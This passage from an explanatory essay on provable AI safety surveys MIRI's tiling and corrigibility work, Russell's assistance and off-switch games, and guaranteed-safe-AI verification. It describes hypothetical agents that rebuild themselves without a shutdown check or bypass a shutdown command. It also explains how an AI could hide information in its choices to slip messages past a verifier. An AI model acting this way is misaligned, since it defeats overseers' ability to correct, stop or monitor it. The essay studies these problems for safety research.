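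A now considers building a faster agent, B, which follows exactly the same rule. Before building B, A has to prove that doing so leads to G. The obvious argument has three steps:

1. B will take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. A can confirm this by reading B's program. So if B does b, then □(b → G).
2. Whatever T proves is true. So □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. B does b, and therefore G.

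The second step fails. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any theory of this kind and any sentence φ,

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. Step 2 needs such a proof for every action B might take, including actions A has never examined. A also cannot switch to a theory with a general rule that everything the theory itself proves is true. That rule would cover the sentence 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem the theory would prove 0 = 1.

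The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ (not φ) to T. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

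A could avoid the difficulty by checking for itself that each of B's actions leads to G. But A would then have to work out in advance everything B will do, and if it could do that, it would have little reason to build a cleverer agent.

An agent that refuses to build a successor would offer little protection, because a developer who wants a self-improving AI would drop the requirement for proof. The theory would then be no help with self-improving AI, which is the case that matters.

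### Partial repairs

The simplest fix is to give A a stronger theory than B. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor cannot approve another that uses T. Strengthening the theory in this way a hundred times allows a hundred generations of successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before, but the last still cannot approve another that uses T.

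Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical devices can avoid this decline. The MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein devised one that uses a number κ whose value the axioms don't specify. Each agent approves successors on the basis of the same theory with κ reduced by one, so every generation can use the same axioms. The guarantee is odd because it covers only the next κ steps. They wrote that such methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzle, and they had only a crude version for agents that deal in probabilities, as any real-world agent must.

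A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a simpler account of the paper, suggested that A need only check that B will never act without a proof in T and will pass on the same restriction. A can establish this without assuming that T is sound, but the reader noted that no descendant could ever adopt a better logic than T. A also still has no proof that the dam will hold, because it has checked only that B follows a rule.

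Another approach used probability. At a workshop in November 2012, the researcher Paul Christiano began work on a theory that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The finished result shows that there is an assignment P that can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. If the probability P(φ) of a sentence φ lies strictly between two numbers a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does. Requiring exact self-description would lead to a paradox, but allowing an arbitrarily small margin of error avoids this. The result does not give a practical way to compute P.

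The newest work on tiling has also moved to probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) and choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In one theorem, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every plan that includes a modification there is an equally good plan without one. The proof is short, but it does not address the original question of whether an agent can trust its later self, because this agent makes only one decision.

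Another theorem lets the agent choose one response at a time, which means it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and get $5 instead of $10. The theorem holds only if the agent never falls into such traps, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

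The same mathematics has been more useful in game theory. Take two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each program can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. Let φ be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so □φ → φ holds. By the theorem, φ is then provable, so both cooperate. In a 2019 paper, announced in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited time to search for proofs.

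### Unproved mathematics and a shutdown button

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) started from the danger of instrumental goals, particularly a superintelligence's incentive to take the resources people are using. Two of the best-known results from this period concerned how an agent should reason about mathematics it has not finished working out, and how to build an agent that does not resist being switched off.

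Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real computer does. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is fixed, but nobody has computed it, so 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which treats such probabilities as prices in a market. Each day an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical sentence, and imaginary traders bet against it. The algorithm is good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

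The paper proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Its prices settle over time, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and often reflect a pattern well before anyone has proved it. This helps with the successor problem, because an agent could assign sensible probabilities to conclusions that it or its successor has not reached yet. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the big open problems. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, its guarantees give no useful limit on how long a price will take to become accurate, and it leaves open how an agent should act on the prices.

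Yudkowsky had raised the shutdown problem in the 2013 conversation. He wanted an agent that pursues a goal and understands that being shut down would prevent it from reaching that goal, but still doesn't try to stop the shutdown. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is 1. Yudkowsky answered that the check was part of the computer, not the agent, and that the agent would build itself a new computer without the check as soon as it could.

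The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, tried to remove the incentive. The agent gets its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a different utility U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a compensation payment f. The designers set f equal to the expected value of U_N if nobody presses the button minus the expected value of U_S if somebody does. With probability p of a press, the agent's expected utility is

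(1 − p) E[U_N | no press] + p (E[U_S | press] + f) = E[U_N | no press].

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it and has no reason to press or guard the button.

However, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to prepare for an orderly shutdown, repair the button if it breaks, or build one into a successor. The paper left open how to design an agent that both accepts shutdown and keeps the button working. Some of Russell's colleagues later tried to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown, in a model called the off-switch game.

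### The closed research

While these problems were still unsolved, MIRI (2017) used its fundraising appeal to announce new lines of research alongside the existing agenda. The new work involved much more engineering, and MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) appealed for software engineers to join. MIRI still described the goal as "difficult, but possible".

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part of the research that most excited him aimed to find practical new foundations for an AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps. Neural networks learn useful behaviour without anybody designing the reasoning inside them, which makes it hard to prove anything about their goals. An AI whose designers understood each part would be easier to reason about, but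 people would use it only if it worked about as well as neural networks.

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a policy of keeping new results private and a fundraiser. At the end of 2018 MIRI had gained only two researchers towards its goal of ten, but a year later MIRI (2019) had added eight, with a ninth due in February. Its research team had doubled in two years. MIRI (2020) called its funding situation good and skipped that winter's fundraiser, so money was not the obstacle either.

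By then Soares had announced that the research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the problem was how MIRI had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying ideas. He also said they had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

MIRI had kept the work private, so outsiders could not answer the question for him, and the next group to try may repeat the mistake.

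The public research did better. Garrabrant and others developed new ways to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published a paper on how training a network for one goal can produce a network that pursues another. It has probably influenced mainstream safety research more than any of MIRI's theorems, and it was about the ordinary neural networks that MIRI was trying to replace in its private work. One of the co-authors, Joar Skalse, later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

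### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining its pessimism. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he could not see a way out through hard work alone. Some MIRI staff found GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, more impressive than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

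In 2023, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an end to large training runs. Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that it was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and that reporters asked about it at a White House briefing. Encouraged by responses like these, MIRI made policy and communication its main priorities in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, who had taken over as chief executive, had recently attended a US Senate forum on AI risk, where guests began by each estimating the chance of doom.

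Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, recorded her disagreement in the strategy statement itself. She thought that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that scientific advisers and regulators needed technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, more than philosophical ones. MIRI did set up a small team under her to study the technical side of regulation. Soares and Yudkowsky had moved further the other way, and now believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at all until it had made people smarter.

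In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online companion, rejects the idea that well-meaning developers should try to build superintelligence first, on the grounds that an AI doesn't acquire its developers' preferences just because they built it. In 2013 Yudkowsky still hoped that some sufficiently careful project, possibly MIRI itself, would build the first superintelligence, but he now tells careful projects not to try.

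A MIRI employee who defended its record during its 2025 fundraiser, stressing that these were personal views, called both the early mathematics and the book a "slam dunk" (MIRI (2025)). The employee thought that the big research push, which the comment dates to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee judged the mathematics a success because other researchers have widely adopted its ideas about agents. That is an achievement for a small charity, but nobody has used those ideas to prove that a powerful AI is safe, which is what MIRI had promised.

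### Mathematics, people or time

MIRI stalled because it could not turn the problems that would certainly arise in a real AI into mathematics. Its researchers did prove several good theorems, but Yudkowsky had chosen their most famous problem, the Löbian obstacle, because it was precise, and he said in 2013 that it might never arise in a real AI. The shutdown problem is easy to explain, but the 2015 paper found no formula for an agent that both allows people to press the button and keeps it in working order. Even sympathetic outsiders struggled to see how the theorems would lead to a safe AI. Around 2017, staff at Open Philanthropy spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this kind of research, and felt that several of their attempts did not capture MIRI's views.

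It is harder to say whether the team was too small. Doubling it did not make the private research succeed, but that was a weak test of Karnofsky's suggestion because it added only eight or nine people, who worked in secret. He had asked for a field like string theory, in which hundreds of researchers read and criticise each other's work.

MIRI says it changed course because time was short, and that is at least partly right. Work on the tiling problem went from partial solutions for idealised logical agents in 2013 to sketches for idealised probabilistic ones in 2025. That wouldn't be considered a failure in pure mathematics, but it is much too slow for a group that expects AGI within a decade.

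But MIRI also made its deadline harder to meet than it had to be. From 2017 it tried to create a new basis for AI that could replace neural networks, which meant catching up with an industry that was spending far more and already had a method that worked. Developing a theory of how to make neural networks safe would have had the same deadline but required much less work. This seems the most likely reason for the 2020 failure, although the closed records make it impossible to be sure. If so, MIRI's experience is stronger evidence against inventing a rival to machine learning than against private safety research that builds on machine learning, as LawZero's does.

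## Can a machine be proved beneficial while it is unsure what people want?

MIRI hoped to give an AI the right goal and prove that the AI would keep it. Stuart Russell assumes instead that people will almost never manage to write down the right goal. His textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In the usual approach to AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this the "standard model" and argues that it is no basis for building more capable machines.

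Russell's replacement has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. Russell (2017) presented an early version in conference slides, where he urged his field to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

### The assistance game

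The assistance game is the mathematical version of these principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in the paper's title. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. On its own, it can lead a machine to adopt those goals as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring them some.

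An assistance game has two players, a person H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, and A_H and A_R, the actions open to each player
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both players act in state s
- Θ, the set of preferences the person might have, of which θ is the actual one
- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which depends on θ
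- P₀(s, θ), the starting probabilities, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ. Only the person sees θ. In each round, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

The reward is shared, so the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples the players make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Somebody working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person did the same, a robot that assumed they were only maximising the value of those two items would learn just that θ is above one half. If every θ was equally likely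 beforehand, the robot's average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that the two kinds are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Russell's essay reports that a robot that solves such a game has non-negative value to the person, under certain assumptions about which preferences P₀ allows for and how biased it is. This is the programme's most direct proof of benefit, but it applies only if someone first gets P₀ roughly right.

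### Why an unsure machine defers

Russell points out that a machine sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. Almost any fixed goal therefore gives a capable machine a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

In their game, a robot is considering an action without knowing what it is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the person always judges correctly. The expected values are:

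- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switch off: 0
- defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot defers because the person will allow the action only if it is good. If the robot could learn nothing more, it could replace the two possibilities with their average, −2, and lose nothing. The uncertainty matters because the person's decision gives the robot new evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who judges correctly is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. MIRI's shutdown proposal made an agent indifferent to its off switch at best, whereas this robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

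### When it stops asking

ITU's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, an account of Russell's ideas for a general audience, describes an AI that asks permission before taking any action. The theorem promises less than that. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. That advantage of 0.2 disappears with a little human error. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, deferring is worth

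0.99 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.89,

so the robot acts without asking. At this level of confidence, it will defer only to somebody who errs less than about 2% of the time. With someone who errs 10% of the time, it stops asking once its confidence passes about 95%.

People would sometimes want a machine to act without deferring to them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the 99% figure is accurate, ignoring the person's mistakes also improves the average result. But the figure may be wrong. If the true probability is still 60%, acting at once is worth −2, while deferring to the same fallible person would have been worth 4.6.

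Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot too unsure of what people want is easy to correct but not much use, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore have to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty instead of making it as unsure as possible.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a MIRI-supported paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), works out what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always takes it. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses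 lower the person's average result by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can raise it.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine still calculates that carrying on is worth more. Its uncertainty about θ does not include the possibility of a typing error. Programming it to obey the command regardless raises the average to 0.9, until the machine finds a way to bypass the point where the person can give the command. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can check rigorously, not on the machine's entire set of beliefs and values being free of critical errors.

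Russell and three colleagues had already suggested a safeguard in which the machine follows orders for a trial period, and keeps following them if its model predicted the person's choices badly. Carey replied with the example of a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts every choice correctly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the model as a subject for future work, so Carey's result limits the use of their theorem without contradicting it.

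### What each side knows

A correctly programmed machine may also act without asking a perfectly rational person, if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a machine that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system. The machine knows which of the two systems its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new, while code for the new system is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new.

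If the machine always asks, the person does best by approving only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine loses nothing by always asking if it can tell the person everything it has observed, and it loses nothing by never asking if the person can tell it everything. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a few messages, makes the machine ask less often. A superintelligence would know much that it could not convey to anyone, so this game is probably a better guide to it than the original one.

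People can also fail to correct a machine that is trying to learn from them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied a robot that helps to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, somebody who wants the first shape should place the next block at the side, while somebody who wants the second could place it at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore only two-to-one evidence for the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape probability b, it now gives it probability 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case, the robot finishes the second shape even if the person wants the first, and nothing the person does at that point can stop it.

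Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chose the move to be informative. Somebody who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top, so if the person places it at the side, the robot can infer that they want the first. They proved that this works in a single step for a special class of games, and tested it on the blocks.

### Making deference a rule

In all of Russell's models, the machine defers because deferring is useful, and it stops when that is no longer true. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate requirement. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The design scores an agent on five things: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. These are weighted so that success at the task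 can never make up for a failure to defer. In the one-round game, the agent's best strategy is always to wait for permission, however confident it is.

Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can accept every correction and still leave people worse off, or it can help them while resisting shutdown. The theorem guarantees benefit as well, but it assumes that people will switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to do more harm than good. The guarantee therefore still depends on human judgement, the weak point of the off-switch game.

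If the five scores are slightly inaccurate, the chance of a failure in one round rises in proportion to the error. The version for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires safety margins that grow with the importance of future rewards. Under the paper's definitions, the weights can meet this requirement only if a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. The bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, and after ten rounds it exceeds 400 million times its starting value. The many-round version might cover a short exchange, but not an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

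### Larger games

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with a handful of possible preferences. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences, in which an assistant helps somebody build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard trial-and-error method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. The paper's method trains a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next move, then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as chess programs do.

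With this assistant, a simulated player needed 179 actions to build a house instead of 245. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

These are good test results, but they come with no guarantee. They also cast doubt on the off-switch theorem's assumption that people's behaviour matches their preferences. Simulated players that pursued their goals almost perfectly were poor predictors of what real people did, and the team got better results by combining planning with recordings of five people. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour needs a good account of how the two differ.

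*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn an average of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The pair may take a long time to reach 63%, because halving the proven limit on the shortfall takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds.

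The proof requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which few people would do. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the machine in the original game never does. The person's preferences may vary from round to round, but the proof assumes that they do not react to anything the assistant does. If they can react, the guarantee fails. In one game with three possible preferences and only two signals, where a perfect round scores one point, every learning method can fall short of the best fixed strategies by at least a sixth of a point per round.

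### Whose preferences, and which ones?

Machines can change people's preferences. Russell's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which can get more clicks by making its users more predictable. The original assistance game fixes the person's preferences, θ, at the start, so it cannot represent this kind of manipulation and therefore cannot rule it out.

Suppose somebody values an evening walk at 10 and an evening of short videos at 3, and a machine could gradually raise the value of the videos to 12. A machine that serves people's future preferences has a reason to do so. One that serves only their present preferences doesn't, but it would also hold a ten-year-old to their current career plans as they grew up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each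 either tends to permit unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious. Russell accepts that this is an open problem for both philosophers and engineers.

The basic game also includes only one person. With three people, an action could be worth +10 to one and −4 to each of the others, so the total would be positive but a majority would vote against it. Even calculating the total assumes that one person's gains can be compared with another's. Russell's essay lists this difficulty as unsolved, along with how to treat the preferences of evil people and of people who mainly want to have more than their neighbours. Russell and others have extended the game to several people, but anyone trying to prove that a machine is beneficial still has to specify who should benefit and how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. Defenders can fairly answer that a fixed objective requires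 the same choice, and that whoever wrote the objective has already made it, perhaps without noticing.

### From games to language models

The theory is furthest from practice for language models. An assistance game begins with an explicit set of possible preferences and a probability for each. A network trained on text has no such list that anyone can inspect, so it is hard to tell whether the theorems' assumptions hold.

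Laidlaw and colleagues outline future work that could close part of the gap. Each chat message would count as an action, and the hidden preference would be a task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. This would probably improve on training for approval, but no theorem guarantees that the judge would be right, and an assistant that learned to fool it would still be rewarded. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, though they would catch only faults that somebody had thought to test for.

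Nayebi suggests ways to measure each of the five scores in existing language models, but says the measures for honesty and side effects work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Agents that use other software for hours would need much richer training data.

### A centre that publishes

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI does much of this work as ordinary academic research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a steady donor. It supported the off-switch paper, and its grants to the centre helped pay for the Minecraft study and the 2026 algorithms. The work also receives public money. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the European Union, as well as Google.

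Unlike MIRI in its closed years, the centre publishes its theorems, so outsiders can find their limits, as Carey did in a paper less than a year after the off-switch game appeared. But grants of this kind do not pay for training frontier models. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game so that university labs could afford to use it, and ran their experiments on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks.

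## What would a safety proof have to contain?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the machine's surroundings behave, and a proof about the machine can be no better than that description. The Minecraft researchers could describe their assistant's whole world because it was a grid of 1,100 blocks, but surroundings outside a game are harder to describe in full.

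Suppose a water company wants an AI to set the chlorine dose at a treatment plant 1,000 times a day. The world model describes how the dose, flow and temperature affect the amount of chlorine in the water. The specification is that the water leaving the plant never contains more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The verifier calculates how likely the AI is to break that rule.

The paper's formal definition has four parts:

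- A policy π takes everything the system has seen and done so far, and returns a probability for each action it might take next.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.
- A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the example, this is the probability that the chlorine stays within the limit.
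- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 to 1.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties can't be given probabilities. The engineers may have good statistics on pump failures but no idea how much water a new factory will use. The model can then allow any demand between 200 and 900 litres a second, and the verifier must show that the rule holds for every value in that range. The paper also requires the model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, which is very hard to check.

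The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that the verifier checks each dose before the pump delivers it. This deals with one objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool. He points out that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for today's verification tools. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answers that a "gatekeeper" should stand between the AI and the world. The AI has to supply a proof with each action, and the gatekeeper only has to check it.

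An AI might still get hidden information past the gatekeeper. If 1,024 different doses would all pass the check, the AI's choice of dose can carry ten bits, and a day's choices could spell out about 200 words. Nora Ammann, another co-author, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) also requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

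### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The rankings do not measure how likely each approach is to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data hide the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Human judges follow their intuition | Improvised tests |
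| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, which an unreadable AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties | Tests that vary a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | Logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Automated attacks on the system from outside |
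| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The methods of levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
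| 9 | | | A reliable upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The top levels for the world model and the specification are less useful than they look. A proof that holds in every possible world can establish that a program never outputs a number above 5, but not how that number affects people. The top-level specification would be a complete account of what humans want, which Russell thinks people will almost never manage to write down.

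A single system might use a near-exact model of its own sensors and a much looser model of the people around it. A specification about those people then depends on the looser model.

### The claim that nothing else will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made a stronger claim a year before the joint paper. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument has four steps:

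1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every structure that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Weaker evidence of safety is no defence, because a clever adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs. It cannot prove a falsehood.

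For a computer considered on its own, the first two steps are sound but less useful than they seem, because a proof may exist that is too long for anyone to write out. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and in the worst case a proof might have to cover them one by one. The second step is weaker still for the world outside the computer. If no proof of safety follows from a set of axioms, the axioms allow a disaster, but the real world may have a feature they omit that prevents it.

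Tegmark and Omohundro also conclude more than their argument supports. Proof may well be the only path to a *guarantee*, but they claim that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. This assumes that an adversary will eventually exploit any system that lacks a proof. That is a reasonable fear about a hostile superintelligence, but they do not show that it must happen.

Their ambitious remedy is to require software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and to build hardware that runs only software with such a proof. The rule would apply to AI chips, the factories that make them, drones and DNA synthesis machines. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. A checker can be very simple, and one for ordinary mathematics takes 300 lines of code.

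Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people could verify. They concede that this might require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

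Automated theorem proving has progressed rapidly, as they expected. But even an excellent theorem prover needs a specification of what to prove and a model of the world the proof is about.

### A year of decisions

Suppose the verifier at the water plant proves that each decision has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. The plant makes 365,000 decisions a year, so the chance that at least one causes harm is at most

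365,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.0365%,

or about 0.04%. This holds even if the failures are not independent.

If there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something fatal, such as a chemical upstream that turns poisonous when it meets chlorine, the overall bound rises to about 1.04%, nearly all of it from doubt about the model. The 1% is somebody's judgement, and a better verifier would not reduce it, because no verifier can detect what the plant's engineers forgot to include in the model.

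Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made the same point in *Probing the Improbable* about expert calculations of disaster risk, using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. A tiny calculated risk deserves suspicion if the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger. Not every mistake would lead to disaster, so the 1% in the example counts only fatal omissions.

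Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that may go wrong at any step. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a policy proven to meet its specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound for the water plant is 99.9% for a day but only 69% for a year. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes again. Renewal helps only if each check can catch errors in the model, because otherwise 365 daily approvals at 99.9% each still give only 69% for the year.

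Ammann proposes pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup, such as one that delivers a fixed dose. The verifier then only has to show that the controlled system will stay, for the next couple of steps, in a state from which the backup can recover. This makes short proofs much more useful, at least for harms that develop slowly enough for the backup to stop them.

A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and activate the backup when they differ. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, so it makes sense to monitor them. But he has a point about the name. One supporter who works on the framework agreed that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer for one layer of protection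 among several.

The critic Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay Ammann answers, says most advocates hope to prove failure rates of 0%. That fairly describes Tegmark and Omohundro, who say compliant hardware would make violations physically impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, such as the one for the water plant.

### Writing down harm

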